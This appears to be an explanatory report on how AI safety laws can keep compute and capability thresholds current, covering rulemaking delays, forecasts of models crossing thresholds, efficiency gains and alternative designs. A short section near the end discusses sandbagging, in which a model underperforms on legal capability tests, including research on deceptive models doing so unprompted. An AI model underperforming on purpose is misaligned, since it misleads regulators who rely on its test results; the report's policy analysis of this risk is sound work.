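# Keeping AI safety laws up to date: adjustable thresholds, standing offices and citizen petitions

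## Why do AI safety laws go out of date?

An AI safety law puts duties on companies that develop powerful artificial intelligence models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious accidents to the government. These laws don't apply to most AI software. They are aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, so each law has to define which models count. The United States, the European Union and California all based their definitions on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, set it at 10^25.

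A number like that is easy to apply but soon goes out of date. How easy it is to correct depends first on the kind of legal text that contains it.

### Statutes and regulations

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts. A regulation, which Americans also call a rule, is a law that a government agency issues under powers that a statute gives it. Only the legislature can change a statute, but an agency can change its own regulation as long as it stays within the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that agencies can update a definition more often and bring more expertise to it, while a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and survives legal challenges that would defeat a regulation. Many laws put a broad definition in the statute and a detailed one in a regulation.

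An executive order, a president's directive to the agencies, is quicker than either but easier to undo. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*).

Legislatures have no fixed timetable for passing or updating statutes. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from the Commission's proposal to adoption. California's Senate Bill 1047 went through both houses between February and September 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Once a statute is in force, a legislature may not revisit it for decades. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, at any dose. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals can cause cancer in animals if the dose is high enough, but Congress did not exempt pesticide residues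 from the ban until 1996.

American agencies usually make regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, described in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days if it is "major", meaning that its economic effects are large. A White House office also reviews the most important rules, which typically adds several months.

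These steps could in theory fit into a year, but they usually take longer. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules it examined closely took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarised a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first listing on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that significant rules with an extra, preliminary round of comment took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without. Legal Planet cautions that the extra round may only be a sign that a rule is complicated or contentious. A rule deciding which AI companies to regulate would probably be both. These figures are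 old and GAO's sample was tiny, so "two to four years" is only a rough guide.

An agency may speed up a rule by skipping the proposal and the comments for "good cause", when the ordinary procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies do this sparingly for major rules. Of the 1,177 they issued between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO counted 128 interim and direct final rules issued without a prior proposal, and 55 of the rules that agencies expedited in this way were responses to COVID-19. Congress can also write a deadline or a shorter procedure into the statute.

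### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nearly all of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Pistillo and colleagues liken compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's performance, measured in operations per second, is the car's speed.

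Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach the EU's threshold and about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers want to know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that well. Ability is a closer stand-in for danger than compute is, but testers can examine a model only after it exists, and it is hard to build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that capture the abilities of a general-purpose model. Compute is cruder, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out computing power can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Compute also correlates with ability. Researchers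 have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a legal threshold therefore generally ends up with a weaker model. The largest training runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms, and the law needs no special exemption for them.

Crossing the compute threshold mostly triggers duties to assess the model and report on it. Under the EU's Act, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about such models, report how they protected the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous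 behaviour. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold is risky, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. The American order's interim definition relied on compute alone, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede that the proxy is imperfect, and they would not let compute alone decide which safeguards a company must adopt. They defend it as a first filter, which needs only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, since further requirements can then depend on tests of the models themselves. This is a good defence, but only while the filter still catches those models.

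### How a definition ages

A legislature may choose the right compute threshold, say 10^26 operations, and ordinary models may still grow past it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, training runs would become 32 times larger during a rulemaking of two and a half years. Chips also get cheaper, so many smaller companies can eventually afford an amount of compute that only a handful of giant companies once used, and duties written for the giants then apply to them. Experience can also show that models of a given size are fairly harmless, which is another reason to raise the threshold.

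More efficient training has the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations and so produce a dangerous model without crossing the compute threshold. The California Senate anticipated this in its May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. After companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly dropped that clause and added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the early version guarded against covering too few models, while the final one guarded against covering too many. The final bill would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but only a new statute could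 have changed the dollar figure.

The most serious problem arises when compute stops tracking risk. Compute is a proxy for a model's ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and either link can easily fail. The first can weaken after the main training run, or pre-training, when developers refine the model with smaller rounds of training (fine-tuning) and other techniques. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute count. A model can thus become much more capable while its official count hardly changes. Views already differ on what to count. A recital to the EU's Act includes operations spent on later enhancement, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and because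 developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines kept passing the threshold, and the Clinton administration kept revising it. Eventually the metric itself became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency with power to change only the threshold could not have fixed this. Likewise, if compute became a useless metric for AI, a regulator could not fix a law that let it adjust the compute threshold but not replace compute with something else.

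An outdated definition leads to two kinds of error. Over-regulation errors impose duties on models or companies whose risk does not justify them, and under-regulation errors exempt those whose risk does.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | Correct: a giant model that can break into critical computer systems, whose developer must test it and report the results | Over-regulation error: a university's translation model, built after 10^26 operations have become cheap |
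| Not covered | Under-regulation error: a model that efficient methods kept below the line, and that can help a novice make a biological weapon | Correct: an email spam filter |

A threshold can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one error while increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better measure or a second look at individual models. A company notices pointless paperwork immediately and has every reason to complain, but the people whom an uncovered model might hurt may learn of the gap only after the harm is done.

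### Rules, standards and the pacing problem

A legislature could avoid setting a number and instead require the developers of dangerous models to take reasonable care. Lawyers call an open-ended requirement like this a standard. A rule is a requirement whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic account of this choice, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules generally take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to work out what it means, as does a court after the fact. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends under a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, because both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

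Order 14110 contained both a standard and a rule. Its general definition, the standard, covered models with high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", and competent lawyers could disagree about whether a given model fits. Its interim definition, the rule, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which can be checked by calculation. A rule is easier to apply, but the effort of drafting it is justified only if it governs enough cases before it has to be redrafted, and in AI that period may be short. A standard stays current for longer, but its meaning may remain unsettled until a court rules on a case, perhaps one arising from an accident the law was supposed to prevent.

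Writers on law and technology call the wider difficulty the pacing problem, meaning that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects it with the older Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments could steer it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing course has become expensive. According to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the mismatch in speed leaves some problems under obsolete frameworks and others without meaningful oversight.

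Some legal scholars conclude from the same history that legislatures should write fewer laws for particular technologies and rely instead on general law, such as negligence and fraud, which judges adapt case by case. This approach avoids definitions that go out of date, but it brings the delay and uncertainty of any broad legal standard.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, doubts the metaphor of a race between law and technology, since it implies that one could measure their relative positions. She identifies four separate problems instead. A new technology may call for a special law, leave people unsure how existing law applies, make an existing rule cover too much or too little, or remove the premise on which a rule rested. An ageing compute threshold has the last two problems. Drafters often try to future-proof a statute with "technology-neutral" wording that names no particular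 technique. Bennett Moses argues that such wording can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot by itself cope with new ones, and that lawmakers should look instead to the institutions around the statute, such as agencies, courts and law-reform bodies.

This leaves three questions for an AI safety law. Which provisions can only the legislature change? Who can change the rest, by what procedure, and how much of that power does the constitution let the legislature delegate? If the officials given that power don't use it, who can force them to act?

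## How fast does a fixed compute threshold drift?

In 2020 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Developers released over 40 such models in 2023 alone, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. By May 2025 there were at least 324. A legislature that had set its threshold at 10^23 in 2020, to cover the two largest models, would have been regulating several hundred models five years later.

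### Models above today's thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and 22 more that it can't confidently rule out. The 33 come from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Epoch puts only two of them above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate it labels speculative. The list includes no models released after mid-2025, so the totals are surely higher by now. It also omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch elsewhere calls the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

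Many of these figures are guesses, because developers often don't disclose their training compute. If a company reveals the size of its model and dataset, or the number of chips and how long they ran, Epoch AI can calculate the total. Otherwise it often works backwards from benchmark scores, using the relationship between score and compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tested this method on such models, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch labels a figure "confident" if it should be right within a factor of three, and "speculative" if it should be right within a factor of thirty. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

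Outsiders know even less about the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers don't publish the technical details. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, some developer should have trained a much bigger model since then. The public can't tell whether one has done so without publishing the compute figure or whether growth has slowed. A regulator can demand the figure from the company, but researchers and citizens who want to show that a threshold is out of date have to rely on estimates.

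Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They start with the total computing done for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They admit that the weights are subjective. They assume that developers will spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute. Finally, they draw models at random from each size class until the models use up that class's share of compute, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

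Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, count all models released by the end of each year:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The intervals are wide, but even the low end for 2028 is three times Epoch's current count at 10^25. The median forecast also has more new models crossing the EU's threshold each year, rising from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every actual count inside the 90% interval, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which weakens the test.

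Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run and reaches a similar estimate of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario gives 10 and its aggressive scenario gives 80. By 2030 the median is 235, and the scenarios range from 61 to 528. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's database, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

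The number of models a law covers could be higher or lower than these forecasts. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a model offered only in China, but it may apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model. Epoch counts each training run once, even if the developer releases several refined versions of the model, while a law might count each version.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. But about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

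### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

If the newly covered models are harmless, a rising count means more over-regulation errors. Under-regulation errors come from gains in algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually express these gains as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year. At threefold a year, a level of ability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 this year. Despite the name, much of the gain may come from better training data.

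The standard estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues reached it in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using pre-training data from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports similar estimates of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about threefold from a study based on falling prices.

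Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, which allowed comparisons between models with no benchmark in common. It estimated a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of ability, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line showed a 16-fold fall per year, while an average weighted by the researcher's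 own judgement gave 60-fold. For the following year, the researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, by a researcher who had worked on some of these estimates, explains why published figures range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Lines like those MIRI used each pass through only a handful of models, and some imply absurd gains of 30,000-fold. The statistical alternatives often assume, falsely, that every company has equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make one estimate up to nine times slower. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates the estimates, but none of the estimates fully captures improvements made after pre-training, which lowers them. The researcher's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

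Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Most of the gains came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Epoch's essay reports that the Transformer's advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP but 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a few older inventions that help more as developers use more compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any legal threshold, and didn't examine gains from better data.

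Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for a law. A legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations because of what the largest models can do, and then needs to know when a smaller company will be able to match them. Catch-up progress is hard to measure well. Three- to sixfold a year is a cautious planning assumption, and the true rate could well be higher.

### What three years and a slow procedure do

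Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that the largest training run is also this size. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the capability will take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Meanwhile the largest run, growing fivefold a year, will reach 10^26 × 5^3, or 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP.

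Ten thousand A100 chips at full speed would need about a year for the original run. The table adds MIRI's 20-fold forecast for comparison, although nobody should trust it for three years in a row:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 10,000 A100s | Time until the capability takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 weeks | 25 months |
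| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | under 2 days | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP | about 1 hour | 9 months |

Chips are getting cheaper too. Epoch's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If training costs follow chip prices, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost a little over $1 million in three years at the threefold rate, and about $140,000 at the sixfold rate. A dollar threshold, like the one in California's vetoed bill, would therefore miss that capability too.

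No single compute threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable while still covering today's dangerous capability. If a regulator raises the threshold along with the largest training run, it exempts developers who can reproduce that capability with between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a percent of the new threshold. If it lowers the threshold to about 4.6 × 10^23 to cover those developers, it will probably have to deal with hundreds of models, since more than 300 were already above 10^23 in 2025. A threshold defined relative to the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year on Kumar and Manning's median forecast, but it would still miss models that reproduce the capability with far less compute.

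Delay makes the error larger. An agency that reviews its threshold once a year and needs eighteen months to change it could take two and a half years to correct for a more efficient method that appears just after a review. By then, the compute needed for the same capability would have fallen about 16-fold at the threefold rate (3^2.5) or 88-fold at the sixfold rate (6^2.5). A threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 6.4 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^24, respectively, to still cover that capability.

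Eighteen months would be quick for an American agency. If the rule took four years, the average GAO found in its small sample, the total delay would be five years and the drift would be 243-fold or almost 7,800-fold, though the trends may not last that long.

Reviewing every three months instead of every year, with the same eighteen-month procedure, would cut the worst case to about 7-fold or 23-fold. Keeping the yearly review but finishing the rulemaking in three months would cut it to about 4-fold or 9-fold. Shortening the procedure helps more because it takes up more of the time. The agency also normally settles on a number when it publishes the proposal, so unless it allows for further progress during the eighteen-month rulemaking, the new threshold will already be about 5 or 15 times too high on the day it takes effect.

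### Ability that training compute doesn't show

These calculations assume that models trained with the same compute at the same time have roughly the same ability. This has become less true since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. After pre-training, developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. According to *Trends in AI*, the best score on Epoch's index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

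Reinforcement learning itself uses compute, but public data is too sparse to show how much developers use for it or how fast that amount is growing.

A compute threshold can miss a small reasoning model that is more capable than a larger model it covers. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it estimates 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model also from OpenAI. On the capability scale devised by Ho and colleagues, o4-mini at its "high" setting scores 2.47 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about eight months of progress at the frontier. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 but not o4-mini, unless the Commission designated o4-mini separately. This is only one pair of models, and the scale may favour o4-mini because reasoning models are especially good at the mathematics and coding problems that fill many benchmarks.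 Ho and colleagues also concede that no single number can fully capture a model's ability.

A training threshold also excludes inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it runs. The "high" setting lets the model use more of it on each answer. The same model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much its user pays, long after its developer has reported a training figure to the government.

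Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, can also keep a capable model below the threshold. Epoch's essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. The same saving on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would produce a copy at 3 × 10^24. DistilBERT was a small language model, and dangerous capabilities may not survive distillation equally well. But a law can treat the copy as a minor model unless it also counts the compute used to train the larger one.

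The best models no longer need the largest training runs. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Yet GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by about a year of frontier progress on Ho and colleagues' scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that reviewers didn't find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. For now, a model's rank by training compute is a poor guide to its rank by ability, but this may change, since developers could apply the new methods to much larger runs.

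### Is compute still a good first filter?

Sara Hooker anticipated much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She also argued that scaling laws don't justify the threshold, because they predict a model's average error during training much better than they predict the particular abilities that matter for a safety law. She concluded that fixed compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

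Heim and Koessler published their defence of compute thresholds two months before Hooker's paper. They claimed only that compute works as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the models. Both sides wrote before reasoning models became common, and the evidence since then has mostly favoured Hooker on the facts. That evidence hasn't settled what lawmakers should do, because every alternative that measures ability directly requires somebody to test the model first.

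Kumar and Manning accept the first-filter argument but show that more models will cross the threshold every year. They suggest either enlarging the regulator and placing lighter duties on less risky models, or narrowing the scope of the rules. Epoch likewise concluded in 2025 that a regulator would have to raise its threshold or cope with a large number of models. Either remedy can work, since a later test can still clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, at some cost to its developer and the agency.

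Neither remedy helps with dangerous models below the threshold, because they get no later test. For these models, the filter argument works only if dangerous capabilities appear first in models large enough to be covered. This is plausible. GPT-5 may have used less compute than its predecessor, but it still came from one of the world's richest developers, and efficiency gains seem to be greatest at large scale. If the assumption holds, regulators can study a new capability in a few large models before many smaller developers acquire it. In the worked example, the compute needed for a capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP falls below the EU's threshold after 15 to 25 months, which is less time than the agency with yearly reviews may need to change its rule.

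## Can a threshold adjust itself?

If an agency needs eighteen months or more to change a threshold, a legislature could write the changes into the statute in advance. Heim and Koessler call such a threshold a dynamic value, as opposed to a fixed value that a regulator has to update. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, also suggests dynamic thresholds. But two reasonable purposes for an AI safety law would require the threshold to move in opposite directions.

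### Up or down?

A compute threshold meant to cover every model that can help a novice make a biological weapon has to fall as training methods improve, because developers can build such a model with less compute. But if the legislature wants the government to examine the newest and least understood models, the threshold has to rise as older models become familiar and the largest training runs grow.

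Two thresholds that could both be called "adaptive" can soon end up far apart. If both start at 10^25 FLOP, one that falls threefold a year, in line with the standard estimate of efficiency gains, reaches 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. One that rises fivefold a year, in line with the compute used in the largest training runs, reaches 1.25 × 10^27, more than 3,000 times higher.

American chemicals law offers a precedent for rules that target unfamiliar products. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and the law treats any chemical missing from the list as "new" and restricts it. A similar AI law would stop restricting a model once regulators understood it well enough. This approach suits a law meant to gather information better than one meant to prevent attacks,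 because a thoroughly studied model can still help someone build a weapon.

Heim and Koessler say that the right direction "is not obvious", partly because better efficiency has two opposing effects. It makes a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also brings more start-ups and academics within the law's reach, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips have only the second effect, so a regulator who raises the threshold in response accepts more risk in return for less paperwork. If society gets better at defending itself, the threshold may also need to fall more slowly than efficiency improves.

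### Scheduled changes

The simplest design is a schedule:

T(t) = T₀ × g^t

Here T₀ is the threshold on the day the law takes effect, t is the number of years since then, and g is a yearly factor fixed in the statute. A legislature worried about a fixed danger might choose g = 1/3, and one interested in the newest models might choose g = 5. Only the model's compute has to be measured, and companies can calculate the threshold years ahead. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a modest schedule of this kind. It would have adjusted its $100 million cost figure for inflation, so the figure would have risen slowly while the price of compute fell.

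A scheduled threshold relies on a forecast, and errors in the forecast compound. If drafters assume that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the true factor is h, the threshold will be wrong by a factor of (g/h)^t after t years. For example, if they assume sixfold yearly gains and the true rate is threefold, the threshold will be eight times too low after three years, and the law will cover many harmless models. The opposite mistake would make the threshold eight times too high, and the law would miss dangerous models. Published estimates of efficiency gains differ by much more than a factor of two.

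Companies can't change the schedule, but they can choose when to train. If the threshold rises fivefold a year, a developer planning a model twice the threshold size can avoid being covered by waiting about five months. If the threshold falls, developers have a reason to train sooner. The statute therefore has to specify whether a model is judged by the threshold on the first day of training or on the day of release.

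### A fraction of the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold dispenses with the forecast:

T(t) = k × C_max(t)

The threshold is k × C_max, where C_max is the compute of the largest training run to date and k is a fixed fraction. With k = 0.1, the law covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 newly covered models a year, which a small regulator could probably handle.

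The regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which companies now tend to keep secret. It can demand the figure from domestic developers but may have no power over foreign ones. It also has to publish the threshold so that smaller companies know whether the law applies to them, but anyone can then multiply the threshold by ten to get the size of the largest run.

What counts towards that run matters more here than under a fixed threshold, because one company's accounting changes the threshold for everybody else. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if only the final end-to-end training counted, without repeated computations and abandoned branches. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list harder cases: whether to count compute used to generate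 artificial training data, work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and learning that continues after a model's release.

A single enormous run could also undo much of the law. If one company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and exempt most of its competitors, along with its own smaller models. Few companies would spend that much just to escape regulation, but one might do it for commercial reasons. The largest model need not be the best, as the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 showed. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that the era of ever-larger pre-training runs is ending. If so, a threshold set as a fraction of the largest run would no longer identify the models with the newest abilities. The design usually under-regulates, because it exempts models with older abilities as the frontier advances, however dangerous those abilities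 are.

### Measuring ability instead

A capability threshold covers any model whose test score reaches a set mark. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the mark can stay the same however efficient training becomes. A legislature interested in the newest models could instead use a relative mark, such as 80% of the best score so far. The EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed figure, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out.

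Tests of a model's abilities come too late to govern its training, and Heim and Koessler rate them easier to cheat than a compute threshold. A low score is also weak evidence of safety, because small changes in a question's wording can change the answer a lot and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability.

Any single test also stops being useful as models improve. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article in the technology outlet QbitAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% fourteen months later, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish between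 the best models. The EU's AI Act took more than twice those fourteen months to get from proposal to adoption.

Saturation is a bigger problem for a relative mark than for a fixed one. In July 2025, a mark set at 80% of the best score would have meant solving about two of the 50 problems, so one lucky answer could have decided whether the law applied. With the best score near 100%, the mark stays at about 80%, and the law covers every model above it, whether or not that model is near the frontier. The relative mark would have worked only in the months between. A fixed mark of 50% would still separate strong models from weak ones, but it would cover more models every year. That is justified only if solving half the problems is a sign of danger.

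The test may also be faulty. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch published a corrected set with 43 problems in the top tier, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems across all tiers. The 5% and the 97.6% therefore come from different versions of the test. A statute that named the original version would have measured models against wrong answers. If it named whatever version Epoch currently publishes, a private institute could change which models the law covers by revising the test.

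OpenAI has withdrawn its backing for two coding benchmarks after finding faulty tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or roughly 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%, and a law covering only models that score 85% or more would then have exempted it. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which inflates scores and can push a weaker model over the threshold.

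A composite index, such as Ho and colleagues' capability scale, handles saturation better because new tests can replace those that no longer distinguish between models. But new results can change the estimated scores of old models, so an unchanged model could suddenly become regulated. An index of general ability may also be a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons. Effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gains since some base year, has similar problems because someone has to choose the test used to measure those gains. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but advise regulators against using it for now.

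*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests leaving the specific test criteria to a regulation, especially if they need frequent changes. The history of benchmarks strongly supports this, but it also means that a capability threshold doesn't really adjust itself, because somebody has to keep replacing the tests for the mark to stay fixed. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which has an 80% benchmark trigger, also needs someone to do this.

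### Could developers fail on purpose?

Heim and Koessler note that a company might design a model to do badly on the legal tests while keeping the underlying ability, a practice known as sandbagging, or might choose convenient tests. They also cite research on the possibility that a deceptive model might underperform without being designed to.

Commercial pressure limits sandbagging for some abilities. A company that sells a coding assistant wants customers to see high coding scores, so it can't easily tell the regulator that the same model is bad at coding. But few customers care how a model does on questions about making pathogens, so a developer could deliberately fail such a test and lose almost no business. Sandbagging is therefore easiest on the tests that matter most to a safety law. A regulator could run the tests itself with full access to the model, but it would still struggle to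 prove that an ability is absent.

Developers may also avoid testing their models for dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to investigate its models or publish what it finds. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on the largest developers for much of what it knows about AI risks.

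Capability tests still need a first filter for choosing which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that requiring tests of every model would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large developers instead of particular models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one:

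R(last year) > $1 billion, or planned R(this year) > $1 billion

R counts only work on broadly capable models, and the dollar figure is illustrative. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute. Other proposals use revenue, which some American state laws combine with a compute threshold.

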